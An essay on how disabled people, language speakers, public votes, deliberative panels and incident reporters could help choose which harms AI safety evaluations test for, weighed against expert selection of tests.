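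The team then wrote 175 prompts, put them to three models and had four people with experience of disability rate the answers. Eighty-one of the prompts were ordinary questions, not attempts to trick the model, and about 14% of the answers to these were harmful. One model told a blind person to check whether an egg was done by touching the hot pan. Another answer gave a person who was afraid to leave the house a long list of things that could go wrong outside. Anyone can see that the answer about the egg is dangerous, but somebody first had to think of asking the question. A therapist who treats agoraphobia would probably have seen the danger in the second answer too, but a filter for offensive language would not have caught it.

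Two raters judged each answer, and although all the raters had experience of disability, the pairs gave opposite verdicts on 27% of answers. Their agreement on answers that expressed pity was only 0.09, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement. They agreed much more about physical danger and stereotypes. A fifth rater with red-teaming expertise settled the disputed cases, so an expert decided the answers on which people with experience disagreed. Including those cases raised the share of harmful answers from 17.5% to 23.6%.

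No group of non-disabled experts rated the same answers. For a loose comparison, Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) looked for similar harms with automated measures in *AccessEval*. They asked 21 models the same questions with and without a mention of disability. Answers to the questions that mentioned a disability tended to be more negative and to contain more stereotypes and factual errors. Evaluators can therefore detect part of this harm without disabled raters. But the automated measures found the largest effects for hearing, speech and mobility, while the disabled raters found the most harmful answers in questions about vision. The models and questions also differed, so these results don't show which method was more accurate. To find out, a researcher could apply both methods to the same answers.

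*Disability Across Cultures* (2025) had disabled people in the United States and India rate comments for ableism, then asked language models to rate the same comments. This could show whether a model can stand in for disabled raters. The same design could test whether experts can, but it would need disability lawyers or occupational therapists to rate the comments instead of models.

### Speakers of a language and members of the public

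Some tests draw on local knowledge without recruiting victims. In July 2026, GSMA, which represents mobile phone operators, and the data-science platform Zindi published a set of tests in eight African languages, including Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba. According to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*, 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 attempts to make a model misbehave, and 4,216 passed validation. The organisers have published no results for particular models.

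The participants were data scientists, and the project did not select them for having experienced harm. Their knowledge of the languages could be very useful, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Hausa. But the largest categories were harmful instructions, illegal activity, misinformation and cybersecurity, which already appear on standard hazard lists, so the project mainly extends familiar threat models to languages that developers neglect. A farmer who had received a bad translation of a pesticide label might have suggested a different test, but the call for data scientists was unlikely to reach her. The project also has no comparison group. Testing English prompts that professional translators had put into Hausa would show which failures only the native speakers' own prompts had found.

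Opening a test to everyone does not necessarily let people choose which harms it covers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise open to any adult living in the United States, in which 457 people enrolled. The researchers wanted to address the criticism that developers' red teams favour categories of harm that the developers created. However, the organisers had already chosen the three tasks: making a meal planner give harmful advice, making a travel assistant produce errors, and making a film assistant reveal spoilers. A mother worried about a chatbot's effect on her son's eating disorder might have fitted that concern into the first task, but none of the tasks covered deepfakes.

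Complaints from ordinary users point to a larger gap. Weidinger and colleagues compared conversations from their own red-teaming exercise and two others with conversations that users had reported for bad behaviour. About 30% of the reported conversations concerned advice and recommendations, compared with between 0.4% and 1.3% of those in the three exercises. The difference is partly because the exercises had other targets, and some users may have reported answers that were merely unhelpful. Even so, a developer that read the reports could find many test scenarios that neither its staff nor volunteer attackers had tried.

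### Radicalisation: a gap that specialists noticed

Domain experts can also find harms that other experts have left out. Many terrorism tests measure practical help to attackers. For example, Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* reports that about a third of answers from 27 models would have given an attacker usable help. In such tests, the user already wants to commit violence, so the results provide little evidence of whether a chatbot could help turn an angry person into an attacker.

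The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the murder of 51 Muslim worshippers in New Zealand in 2019, built a test for this earlier stage. Mackenzie Rice, an adviser at the foundation, told The Wayfinder that her team had noticed that much existing work concerned attack planning, weapons and propaganda. The test simulates conversations in which users look for information about extremism or express a grievance. A chatbot fails if it endorses or introduces a grievance closely linked to violent extremism, or complies with a request it should refuse. The best of the 11 chatbots tested almost never encouraged a user's extremist grievance, but some smaller and open models did worse.

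Specialists chose radicalization to violence as a harm to test for. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, by Windeler and Rice, explains that the scenarios came from research on publicly available material. A panel that included researchers and practitioners who work with people leaving extremism then checked the scenarios. Governments, civil society groups, researchers and technology platforms helped write the scoring rule. Survivors or former extremists may have taken part through the civil society groups, but neither account says they chose the harm. Other specialists have since addressed the same problem in ISD's *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026), which builds on more than a decade of research into online extremism and presents a method that also covers companion chatbots.

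The case suggests that evaluators should consult people whose experience fits the step in the threat model they are examining. Survivors of the mosque shootings can describe what the attack did to them and their community, which helps evaluators judge its severity, but they can't be expected to know how the killer's grievance grew. A former extremist, or a counsellor who has worked with dozens of former extremists, may know a good deal about that.

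The practitioners also thought it especially important that a chatbot direct people in serious distress to professional help. But neither human nor AI judges could apply this criterion consistently, so the foundation left those results out of the pass rate and reported them separately. Kim, Tanase and Mallon instead kept pity among their categories even though the raters hardly agreed on it. Leaving out an unreliable measure makes a score easier to trust, but developers who want a better score then have no reason to work on something that frontline workers consider vital.

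### The costs to the people who take part

Looking for harms aimed at them can hurt people. Kim, Lim and colleagues measured how their 20 Korean participants felt immediately before and after the 45-minute task. The effect size in the table is the average change divided by how much the changes varied between participants. By convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Measure | Change after the task | Effect size |
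|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative feelings | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 |
| Collective self-esteem, or regard for one's group | Fell | 0.47 |
| Individual self-esteem | No clear change | – |
| Positive feelings | No clear change | – |

Participants' collective self-esteem fell mainly because they felt less worthy as members of their group and thought others valued it less. Their own opinion of the group did not clearly change. One participant said the chatbot's insults felt as if "the whole world is speaking to me", because the chatbot had learned from what society had written.

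Five of the 20 participants had reactions that led the researchers to recommend further support. One felt her heart pounding and accepted the chatbot's insults instead of contesting them, and others felt ashamed or feared for their future. Many participants also felt proud of exposing the prejudice, and 14 wanted more than 45 minutes. The researchers did not follow up with participants, so nobody knows how long the distress or the pride lasted. They also had no control group, and attacking a chatbot that was prejudiced against someone else's university might have been upsetting too.

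These reactions occurred despite careful safeguards. A counselling psychologist helped design the protocol, and the researchers rejected seven applicants whose questionnaire answers suggested a risk of renewed trauma. They warned participants twice about the content, watched for distress during the session and paid people in full even if they stopped early. Afterwards they offered a guided breathing exercise, a debriefing and details of free counselling. The study did not test which of these measures helped. The screening was right, but it may have excluded some of the people whom the prejudice had hurt most. An evaluator would need another way to learn from them.

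The researchers suggest rewarding participants for finding good answers as well as bad ones. One man, whose attacks all failed, had repeatedly described himself as inferior to provoke the chatbot and felt ashamed afterwards. If safe answers had counted as findings, his attempts would still have produced some.

Scoring and sorting can be painful too. Felkner, Thompson and May note that researchers from the affected community spend hours reading accounts of hatred towards people like themselves. To spare them, the team tried using GPT-3.5 to extract the stereotypes from survey answers, but it did so badly that they rejected it. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so this is worth testing again, with people from the community checking a sample.

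The comparison at Google DeepMind suggests another way to reduce the burden. If members of a group are no better than outsiders at provoking a chatbot, evaluators could ask them to propose scenarios and judge a limited number of answers, and have others do most of the provoking. One study of one chatbot is weak evidence for a general rule, but the change would have little downside and would spare members of the group from having to argue for their own inferiority.

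### Does disadvantage give people better knowledge?

Many of these studies rely on standpoint theory, the idea that people's social position affects what they can easily learn, and that disadvantaged people are better placed to understand some things about the system that disadvantages them. Patricia Hill Collins (1986), in *Learning from the Outsider Within*, gives the example of Black women who worked as servants in white American homes. They saw their employers' private lives up close, while the employers could remain ignorant of theirs.

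The idea is plausible for AI for two reasons. Someone who suffers from a failure has a strong reason to notice it, whereas the people who designed the system may never encounter it. A disadvantaged person may also have to learn how the people in charge think to get by. The Korean tutor had to know what wealthy parents wanted, but they didn't need to know anything about him. Most defenders of the theory don't claim that every victim is right. The philosopher Alison Wylie (2003) argues in *Why Standpoint Matters* that the advantage is neither automatic nor general, and that one has to find out where it exists. The sheep farmers fit this version well, because they understood grazing better than the scientists did, but not soil chemistry.

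Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, a philosopher at Georgetown University, accepts much of this, but in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020) he objects to a common way of applying it, which is deferring to whichever member of a disadvantaged group happens to be present. He describes a colleague who thought Táíwò should write about a subject because he is Black. Táíwò points out that advantages many Black Americans lack helped him get into the room, and that the people who most need to be heard are usually not there. He also argues that people don't learn what caused their suffering just by going through it.

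The AI studies give Táíwò's objection a good deal of support. Kim, Tanase and Mallon recruited their workshop participants through a network for disabled employees, so the workshops probably included few people whose disability keeps them out of work. WinoQueer's respondents were mostly American and younger than the community as a whole, and the survey excluded anyone under 18, although teenagers may be the people most hurt by a chatbot's remarks. Very few respondents in the survey of Jewish people were Sephardi, Mizrahi or Persian, and the researchers received too few stereotypes about such subgroups to report meaningful results.

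The 100 disabled employees can't speak for all disabled people, but a team of experts with no disabled members is hardly in a better position. This is a good reason to invite the employees, but not to treat their list as complete. How much it matters that participants are unrepresentative also depends on what they report. A single blind person who reports the advice about the hot pan has found a real danger, however unusual her life may be, because anyone can check it. But her view alone is weak evidence that blind people care more about pity than about bad career advice, so the evaluator needs to hear from many others on that question.

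Táíwò instead proposes that people work together on the problem itself, and his example is the poisoned water of Flint, Michigan. After the city changed its water supply in 2014, residents complained about the water's colour and smell while officials insisted that it was safe. The residents then contacted engineers at Virginia Tech and collected hundreds of samples for them. The engineers analysed them and found dangerous levels of lead. The residents had known that something was wrong but could not have identified the lead by taste, and the engineers had no reason to test Flint's taps until the residents called.

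## How can affected people be asked which harms to test?

Evaluators can ask people to rank harms, write stories about them, discuss them for several days or report them when they happen. None of these methods produces a finished test, and some of the answers can't be turned into one. The closest attempt to choosing evaluations by public vote, in the United States in 2023, ran into this problem almost immediately.

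### A public vote on AI risks

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes an exercise that the research organisation ran with OpenAI over two weeks in June 2023. The organisers wanted the results to guide the choice of evaluations, partly because that choice is specific enough for a company to act on. OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience", which meant it would attend a discussion with participants, consider the results and reply to them in the report.

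The organisers recruited 1,000 people who matched the US population by age, gender, income and region. Each participant saw two statements at a time and chose the one they preferred. Every statement completed a sentence about what the participant wanted to make sure of "when it comes to making AI safe for the public". The organisers wrote 92 statements in advance, and participants could add their own to the vote. After the organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive entries and demands that nobody could act on, 44 statements from participants remained, for a total of 136.

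Each statement received a "priority score" based on how often it won and lost. In the voting method that Matthew Salganik and Karen Levy set out in *Wiki Surveys* (2015), a score of 67 means that a statement has an estimated 67% chance of beating a randomly chosen rival when a randomly chosen person votes. The 136 statements make 9,180 possible pairs, too many for one person to judge, so the method combines many people's partial comparisons. The scores are relative, so some statements would have scored below 50 even if all 136 had described catastrophes.

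| What participants wanted to make sure of | Score | Could an evaluator test a model for it? |
|---|---|---|
| People fully understand AI systems and do not over-rely on something they don't understand | 67 | Partly, but only in a study that includes users |
| There is enough regulation to make AI good for society | 66 | No, this is a matter for lawmakers |
| AI has controls for checking facts, detects hate speech and planned violence, and does not answer harmful questions | 64 | Yes |
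| People use AI to help and not to hurt | 64 | Only after someone has chosen particular harms |
| Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and the people with access to its development are open about what each part does | 63 | Mostly not, since openness concerns the company |

Participants had written all five winning statements. If their statements had been no more popular than the organisers', the chance of this would have been about 3 in 1,000. *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), by Citizens Foundation, the organisation behind the voting platform, concludes that the public expanded the experts' agenda rather than just confirming it. That may be true, but some of the winning statements were very broad. Hardly anyone objects to AI helping people, whereas a statement about a particular harm gives many voters a reason to prefer the other statement in the pair. Paired voting may therefore favour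 broad statements, which are the hardest to test.

### Why so many answers concerned governance

The organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories. The three with the highest average scores were oversight, understanding and governance, which concern how people deal with risks rather than which harms might occur. Misuse came fourth, the highest of any type of harm. An evaluator can test for misuse by asking a model for help with a scam, but prompting a model can't show whether a company has enough outside supervision. For oversight and governance, the Collective Intelligence Project suggested examining companies' internal policies instead.

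The wording of the question probably contributed to this result, since someone who is asked how to make AI safe may reasonably answer "with regulation". The organisers' own statements also covered who should measure risks and whether the public should see the results, and governance was the largest category, with 32 statements. Asking which harm developers should test for first would have produced more usable answers, but the organisers would not have learned that people cared more about supervision than about any single harm. A developer that responds only by running more tests will not give these people the supervision they asked for.

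The organisers relied on experts to translate the public's worries into possible tests. *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen, 2023) quotes the project's founders on the need for experts. Divya Siddarth said that one can't simply ask people what evaluations they would design, and Saffron Huang said that experts know what it is plausible to evaluate. The organisers asked a few participants for feedback on their recommendations, but the 1,000 voters never had a chance to rank the possible tests.

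### What became of overreliance

Six participants who had volunteered joined a follow-up round table with OpenAI. One used ChatGPT every day and compared it to satellite navigation, which has left people less used to memorising routes. She feared that AI would also make people less used to thinking for themselves, and saw herself "falling into that same trap". Another worried that governments and other people would rely on AI for so many decisions that he would lose control over his life.

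The organisers then recommended tests for overreliance, which they defined as taking less part in decisions, accepting a model's answers uncritically and neglecting other sources. Researchers could, for example, attribute the same false claim to a chatbot or a person and measure how often people believe it. The organisers also wanted longer studies of whether people lose skills. These tests and studies require human participants, so they cost more than sending prompts to a model.

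The evidence that the public put overreliance first is weaker than it seems. The winning statement combined overreliance with a demand that people understand AI, so nobody could vote for one without the other. The category that covered effects on critical thinking, literacy and creativity ranked 12th of 15. The proposal therefore rested largely on that combined statement and a conversation among six volunteers. It was still a good proposal because the volunteers described a plausible way for the harm to develop, which deserved study even if they were not typical.

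In its reply, OpenAI pointed out that it had already discussed overreliance in the GPT-4 system card in March 2023, three months before the vote. It agreed that the problem needed more thorough evaluation but did not promise a particular test or give a date. Andresen had gone further that September, writing on OpenAI's forum that the ranked list would inform model evaluations and release criteria.

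OpenAI later tested for one kind of reliance. Its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported that some early testers had spoken to the model as if they had formed a bond with it, and called for more research on emotional reliance. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people, in which those who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. That October, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. The tests examine how a model responds to someone who seems to be growing attached to it at the expense of their relationships or wellbeing.

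OpenAI's announcement credits mental health experts and does not mention the 2023 vote. Reported harm is a more likely influence than the vote. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fostered his dependence on it and contributed to his death. OpenAI wrote that month that one of its models had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and that it was troubled by recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. The company may have had several reasons for the work, and its research on the subject began before the lawsuit, but it has linked the work to its testers' observations and to users in distress.

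If OpenAI had followed the vote's ranking literally, it would have left this test for emotional reliance until almost everything else was done. The statement that people should not get overly attached to chatbots as friends or romantic partners scored 37, among the five lowest. Few participants in June 2023 are likely to have known anyone who had become this attached. Public rankings can show what people worry about now, but they are a poor way to detect a harm that few people have encountered.

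### Stories and imagined uses

A ranking also leaves out how people think a harm would come about, which they can explain by writing scenarios. *Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023) collected 156 short stories from people in the European Union about how generative AI might harm the news within five years. A third of the writers were news consumers, a third were content creators such as journalists and copywriters, and a third worked in information technology. After reading a summary of what the technology could and could not do, they each wrote about 300 words with a main character from their own group, a setting in their own society and a plot that led to harm.

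The researchers removed 20 stories that were off topic and 17 that showed at least two signs that the writer had used a chatbot or rushed, such as finishing in under 20 minutes. They sorted the harms in the remaining 119 stories into ten themes and fifty specific impacts. All three groups wrote about job losses and misinformation. News consumers wrote more than the others about wellbeing, content creators described the decline of journalism in the most detail, and technology workers paid more attention to security.

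These stories contain much of what goes into a threat model. In some, a character spreads fake news on purpose, while in others a journalist under commercial pressure publishes AI-written text without checking it. An evaluator would test for the first by asking a model to fabricate a report, and for the second by measuring how often the model invents a source for an honest user. If people had only voted for "misinformation", evaluators would not have learned about this difference.

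The method depends on what the writers can imagine. None of the stories mentioned AI's environmental harms, which experts often list, though the instructions had directed everyone towards the news. Of the 119 writers, 106 were white and about 70% had a degree. Nobody checked whether the plots could happen, but Kieslich and colleagues suggest that experts or a further survey could rate their plausibility and severity. Having experts rate the stories makes sense, provided they give reasons for rejecting any. Otherwise they could discard a harm just because it was unfamiliar.

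In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked 295 people in the United States about uses of AI before asking about harms. Participants imagined an AI system much like today's and a more capable one five to ten years later. They listed tasks for each system and picked the task that AI would change most. For that task, they described the harms that might result from misuse and from poor performance, who would suffer most and how serious the harms would be. Finally, they described the good and bad effects of not developing the application, and about 83% said it should be developed.

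Each participant named a use of AI, a harm it could cause and the people it would hurt, which gives an evaluator a good start on a test scenario. Participants mentioned some harms that expert lists covered less fully, such as patients losing trust in their doctors. They rarely mentioned two harms that experts do list, environmental damage and the conditions of people who label training data. This supports using both groups' lists, but the study did not check which of the extra harms were real.

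How often people mentioned overreliance depended heavily on the question. It appeared in 9.5% of answers about misuse and 6.8% of answers about poor performance. When the researchers asked what would be better if nobody developed the application, 26.4% of answers mentioned being less dependent on technology, and 20.7% mentioned learning skills and knowledge. People who don't think of lost skills as a harm of using AI may still see keeping them as a benefit of going without it. An evaluator who wants to hear about gradual harms should therefore ask both what harm an application could do and what would be better without it.

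The harms participants mentioned most often were not necessarily the ones they rated most severe. They rated harms to learning and personal development, which include overreliance, about 4.4 on average on an eight-point scale. Physical harm averaged 6.7 when it came from misuse and 6.3 when it came from poor performance. The percentages are approximate because GPT-4 sorted about three quarters of the answers, and its agreement with the human researchers ranged from moderate to very high depending on the question.

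### Panels with time to learn

A deliberative panel gives a small group several days to consider a subject that may be new to them and to question experts, while an online survey gives a larger group perhaps half an hour. *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) describes a panel on high-risk AI that Zhang organised, which Brookings dates to October 2023. Forty randomly selected US residents from 21 states met online over eight days. Eight computer scientists and AI ethicists explained how AI works and how governments regulate it. The participants discussed systems that use search histories, health records, images of faces and government data.

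The panel agreed that an AI system causes serious harm if it violates people's human or civil rights, even when it is "technically correct". This standard could change how tests are scored. If police use face recognition to identify everyone at a lawful protest, the system may be perfectly accurate and still fail. But the panel was not choosing tests, and much of its work concerned responsibility. Most participants wanted courts and government agencies, not developers, to decide who is accountable when AI causes harm.

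Zhang reports that nearly all participants felt able to explain AI to someone else by the end. This is encouraging, though participants were assessing themselves and Zhang advocates such panels. The choice of speakers matters at least as much as what participants learn. A group that hears only from computer scientists and ethicists may never consider something that every helpline worker knows. Random selection will not fill this gap, since a panel of 40 has only about a 4% chance of including a victim of a harm that has affected one person in 1,000. Organisers could solve much of this problem by inviting victims to speak to the panel alongside the experts.

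Discussion can also make people's views more alike. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* reports that the attitudes of people who used AI and people who didn't had moved closer together after a forum linked to Meta. They may have learned from one another, or some may have deferred to more confident speakers. Agreement can lead to a worse choice of tests if the one person who dropped her objection was right. Organisers can reduce this risk by recording each person's priorities before and after the discussion and publishing the minority's reasons.

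Panels are also slow and fairly expensive, since organisers pay participants, experts and facilitators. A team with a few days to test a new model can't convene one. It could use the conclusions of a panel that met earlier in the year, though this works better for general priorities and scoring rules than for individual prompts.

### Reports that nobody asked for

People harmed by AI often report it without being asked. The AI Incident Database, a public collection launched in 2020, accepts reports from anyone, usually with a link to news coverage. Editors review the reports and group those about the same event. Each record describes which system was involved, what happened and to whom, which evaluators can use to try to reproduce the failure. With a chatbot, this may only require sending the same messages again, though the developer may have changed the model since.

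Evidence from medicine suggests that victims' reports add information to those of professionals. In Britain, doctors have reported suspected side effects of medicines through the Yellow Card scheme since 1964, and patients across the country have been able to do so since 2005. *Evaluation of Patient Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions to the UK 'Yellow Card Scheme'* (Avery et al., 2011) compared about 26,000 reports from two years, a fifth of them from patients. Patients reported somewhat different drugs and reactions, described the effects on their lives in more detail and identified possible side effects that needed investigation. Researchers have rarely made a similar comparison between victims and experts for AI.

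A report of harm doesn't prove that AI caused it. Someone who becomes isolated while using a chatbot, for example, may have turned to it because they were already lonely. The number of reports is also a bad measure of how common a harm is, because news coverage of one case prompts other people to come forward. And people can't report harms they haven't noticed, such as the slow loss of a skill.

Incident reports are good evidence that a harm should be tested for, but a developer that relied on them alone would add each new test only after someone had been hurt.

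### How patients and clinicians agree on priorities

The James Lind Alliance, founded in Britain in 2004, has a method for combining the knowledge of patients and professionals. It helps them agree on which unanswered questions about a condition researchers should study first. The process often takes a year or more and works roughly like this:

1. Patients, carers and clinicians form a steering group with a neutral adviser and decide what the project will cover.
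2. An open survey asks people with experience of the condition what they want research to answer.
3. Information specialists combine similar answers, rewrite them as questions that researchers could study, and remove those that existing research has already answered.
4. A second survey reduces the list to a shortlist, often of about 25 questions.
5. Patients, carers and clinicians meet, discuss the shortlist in small mixed groups and agree on a top ten.
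6. The group publishes its list and takes it to research funders.

The 2023 exercise had no equivalent of the third step before its vote. Participants ranked each other's raw statements, and experts worked out afterwards which ones could be tested. An AI version of the Alliance's method would turn the statements into testable questions before the ranking. "Over reliance" might become "Do people who use a chatbot for a month get worse at spotting its mistakes?" Specialists would check whether anyone had already answered this question, and participants would rank it against other possible tests. The organisers could send demands for regulation to lawmakers instead of having participants rank them against questions about models.

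The method leads to different priorities from those of registered clinical trials. *Patients', Clinicians' and the Research Communities' Priorities for Treatment Research* (Crowe et al., 2015) compared such trials with the results of 14 of the Alliance's projects. Drugs made up 18% of the treatments that patients, carers and clinicians wanted researchers to study, compared with 37% of the treatments in trials without commercial sponsors and 86% in commercial trials.

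Part of this mismatch arises because a company can sell a drug but has less to gain from showing that exercise works. The comparison does not show that patients' health would improve if researchers followed the shared list. Because patients and clinicians drew up the lists together, it also can't distinguish their separate priorities. It is therefore better evidence for asking people outside the research industry, including practising professionals, than for choosing patients over experts.

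The Alliance's approach has weaknesses that would carry over to AI. People with time and confidence are more likely to answer surveys and attend workshops, and the steering group can exclude a subject before consulting anyone else. Rewriting an answer as a question can also change its meaning. For example, if a patient asks why nobody warned her about a treatment, the organisers may turn her complaint into a question about leaflets. They can catch such errors by showing people the rewritten question beside the original answers, and patients in the steering group can help with this.

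### Language models in place of people

Because consultation takes so long, some researchers have asked language models to play the people affected. *Who Sees the Risk?* (Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to list users and other affected people for three AI systems. For the medical system, the list included surgeons, nurses, patients and relatives. A language model then selected risks for each role from an IBM catalogue. The researchers reworded each description in six ways, ignored any rewording that produced no risks, and kept only the risks that appeared for all the remaining rewordings.

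They counted a conflict whenever at least two roles differed over a risk. This happened for 20 of 30 risks in fraud detection, 14 of 25 in self-driving vehicles and 10 of 47 in medical diagnosis. Some of these conflicts may have come from the wording rather than the roles, because a single unsuccessful rewording removed a risk from a role's list.

A team could run this procedure in an afternoon and might notice that it had forgotten the patients' relatives. But no surgeon or relative took part, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that invented stakeholders may miss the complexity of real situations and suggest using feedback from real people in later work. The simulated patients also had to choose from an existing catalogue, so they could not have named a harm missing from it.

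Other researchers have compared simulations with real people and found that they often represent minorities poorly. Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared models' answers to opinion polls with those of 60 groups in the US population. The match was poor for several groups, including widowed people and those over 65, and telling a model to answer as a member of a group did not solve the problem. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared four models' answers with those of 3,200 people with 16 identities. The models' answers were often closer to what outsiders imagined about a group than to what its members said, and they varied less than the members' answers.

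That is a serious defect because evaluators consult members of a group to learn what outsiders don't know. A simulated blind user might never mention trying to cook an egg, and instead complain about pictures without descriptions, a problem any developer could have guessed.

Simulations do better when they start from real interviews. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model predicted participants' answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Its accuracy also differed less between racial and ideological groups than when it had only a demographic description of each person. An evaluator could interview victims and then put follow-up questions to a simulation of them. This wouldn't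 replace the interviews, and success on familiar survey questions is weak evidence that a model can predict which new harm a person would notice. Newer models may be better at this. Evaluators could check by hiding some of the victims' real answers from the model and asking it to predict them.

### Consultation without influence

Even a well-designed consultation can leave every test unchanged. Sloane and colleagues (2020), in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which a company involves people to make its product look more legitimate. They add that participation is often work, sometimes unpaid, and that a single consultation can take people's knowledge without giving them a lasting say. Birhane and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, see promise in participation but worry that companies may co-opt it, especially when nobody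 has specified what it should achieve or who should benefit.

Speakers at a 2024 workshop described similar problems, according to the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025). Tawanna Dillahunt of the University of Michigan distinguished between sharing decisions with a community from the start and asking for its views after the important choices have been made. Gloria Washington of Howard University said that developers often involve communities only after something has hurt them, and that the communities then have to give up time and money.

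The evidence on whether this criticism applies to the 2023 exercise is mixed. OpenAI did not name a decision that the vote would affect or promise a specific test in its reply. It later adopted a test of emotional reliance, which voters had ranked near the bottom. On the other hand, the organisers had told participants only that the results would inform decisions at AI companies, and OpenAI did what it had agreed to do, including publishing a reply. The exercise was also a pilot, and its answers would have been hard for anyone to use. There is no good evidence that OpenAI took part for show or that the vote changed a test, and participants had no way to find out whether their votes had mattered.

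The Collective Intelligence Project concluded that public input has to be tied to actual decisions. For example, a developer could announce that it will add three tests for everyday harms before its next major release and ask people to choose them from a shortlist. The deadline for answers would have to fall before the evaluation team starts building tests, because changing them later would be difficult. The developer would then publish which tests it had adopted, when it would run them and why it had rejected the others.

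Naming a decision makes answers easier to use, but it can prevent people from raising something the developer hadn't considered. An open survey before the shortlist, as in the James Lind Alliance's method, would reduce that risk. Developers can't promise to run a test before they know whether it is feasible, and a more urgent danger may appear in the meantime. They should instead promise to explain each choice, while remaining free to refuse a test.

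If a company published its refusal to test for a harm, participants could raise the refusal again if that harm occurred. They could also hold the company to the requests it had accepted. If OpenAI's 2023 reply had named one test of overreliance and a date for it, anyone could have checked later whether the company had run it.

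## Can affected people's judgement replace expert selection, or only complement it?

Affected people could replace experts in judging how bad a harm is and how much of it to accept, but not in judging how likely it is or whether a test can detect it. Prioritising harms depends on all four judgements, so it requires both groups. The possible rules for combining their judgements differ greatly in how much power they give to affected people.

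### The case for letting affected people decide

The best argument for replacing experts is that people should consent to the risks they bear. A surgeon knows far better than a patient how often an operation kills people, but the patient decides whether to have it because the patient's life is at stake. An AI developer has less right than the surgeon to decide alone, since it earns money from an image generator while the women whose photographs users might misuse bear the risk. The National Academies' *Understanding Risk*, a 1996 study edited by Paul Stern and Harvey Fineberg, describes an extreme case of officials accepting risks on other people's behalf. Early in the Cold War, two US government bodies ran radiation experiments, some without the consent of the people exposed, and justified them on grounds of national security. The experiments caused widespread outrage when the public found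 out.

Many experts also depend on developers for their income. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, cite doubts about the effectiveness of impact assessments conducted by companies that profit from the technology. Unlike a victim, even an honest evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason not to insist on a test that would delay a release.

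But a developer could deal with the conflict of interest by hiring experts who have no stake in the company, so this argument supports independent experts at least as much as it supports victims. The argument from consent would still count against independent experts. Its weakness is that a patient who refuses an operation decides only for herself, whereas one list of tests affects everyone. If deepfake victims chose the whole list and left out biological weapons, they would be imposing the risk of an epidemic on millions of people without their consent, which is what they object to developers doing.

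### The case for expert control

People who favour expert control can point to aviation. The National Academies observe that airline safety improved fairly steadily for long periods, and that the public trusted the institutions responsible even though few citizens understood the technology. Passengers don't choose which engine parts to inspect, and most would not want to, but they have good reason to trust the people who do because they can see how rarely planes crash. AI evaluators have no comparable record, so aviation is better evidence that expert control can work than that AI developers have already earned that control.

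Experts also know what is feasible. In 1989 the US government agreed to clean up the Hanford nuclear weapons site in Washington State by 2018, because thirty years seemed a reasonable time. According to the National Academies, one milestone involved removing tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, from the groundwater, which no existing technology could do. Affected people could make a similar mistake by demanding a test that proves a chatbot will never produce a sexual deepfake. Evaluators can't prove this, even if they show that the chatbot refused 10,000 requests, because it might still comply with a later one.

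The case for expert control is weak for sexual deepfakes, because the harm is well documented, a basic test is quick to run, and evaluators would have little to keep secret. Victims could judge well whether evaluations should test for this harm and what should count as a failure. They would still need engineers to build an automated grader, and other users would also deserve a say if a strict threshold made an editing tool refuse ordinary edits.

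Replacing expert selection is harder to justify when the harm is an epidemic started with a chatbot's help. No such epidemic has happened, so there are no survivors to consult, and because almost anyone could die in one, "affected people" would mean the general public. The public would depend on specialists to explain which step in making a pathogen is hardest and how much a model helps with it. Even if the public had the final vote, the specialists who briefed them would therefore hold much of the power.

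Even for an epidemic, though, expertise does not settle every question. Suppose biologists estimate that releasing a model would add a 1 in 10,000 chance of an epidemic each year but would also speed up vaccine research. Virology cannot determine whether the faster research is worth the added risk. The public has as good a claim to decide that as virologists do, provided it has an honest account of the risk.

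### Details too dangerous to share

Some tests produce information that could help an attacker. If a biologist told a public panel which step of an attack a model had explained best, any member could pass it on. This is a good reason to keep test results secret, but a panel can choose which harms to test for without knowing the name of the pathogen, the prompts that worked or the model's answers. It needs to know roughly how many people an attack could kill, how likely specialists think it is, how long a test would take and which other tests it would displace.

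In *Assessing Homeland Security Risks*, Lundberg and Willis (2015) took this approach to ten hazards facing the United States. They drew on open-source data to describe the yearly risk from each hazard using the same attributes, so that readers could compare them. A developer could prepare similar summaries for deepfakes, overreliance and help with weapons.

Trust is harder to secure, because a panel can't check an estimate if the evidence behind it is secret. Specialists who want more money for their field could exaggerate a danger, and a developer in a hurry could play it down. The panel could appoint its own specialist to sign a confidentiality agreement, read the full results and report only whether the summary the panel was given is fair. The panel would still have to trust this specialist, but it would have made the choice itself.

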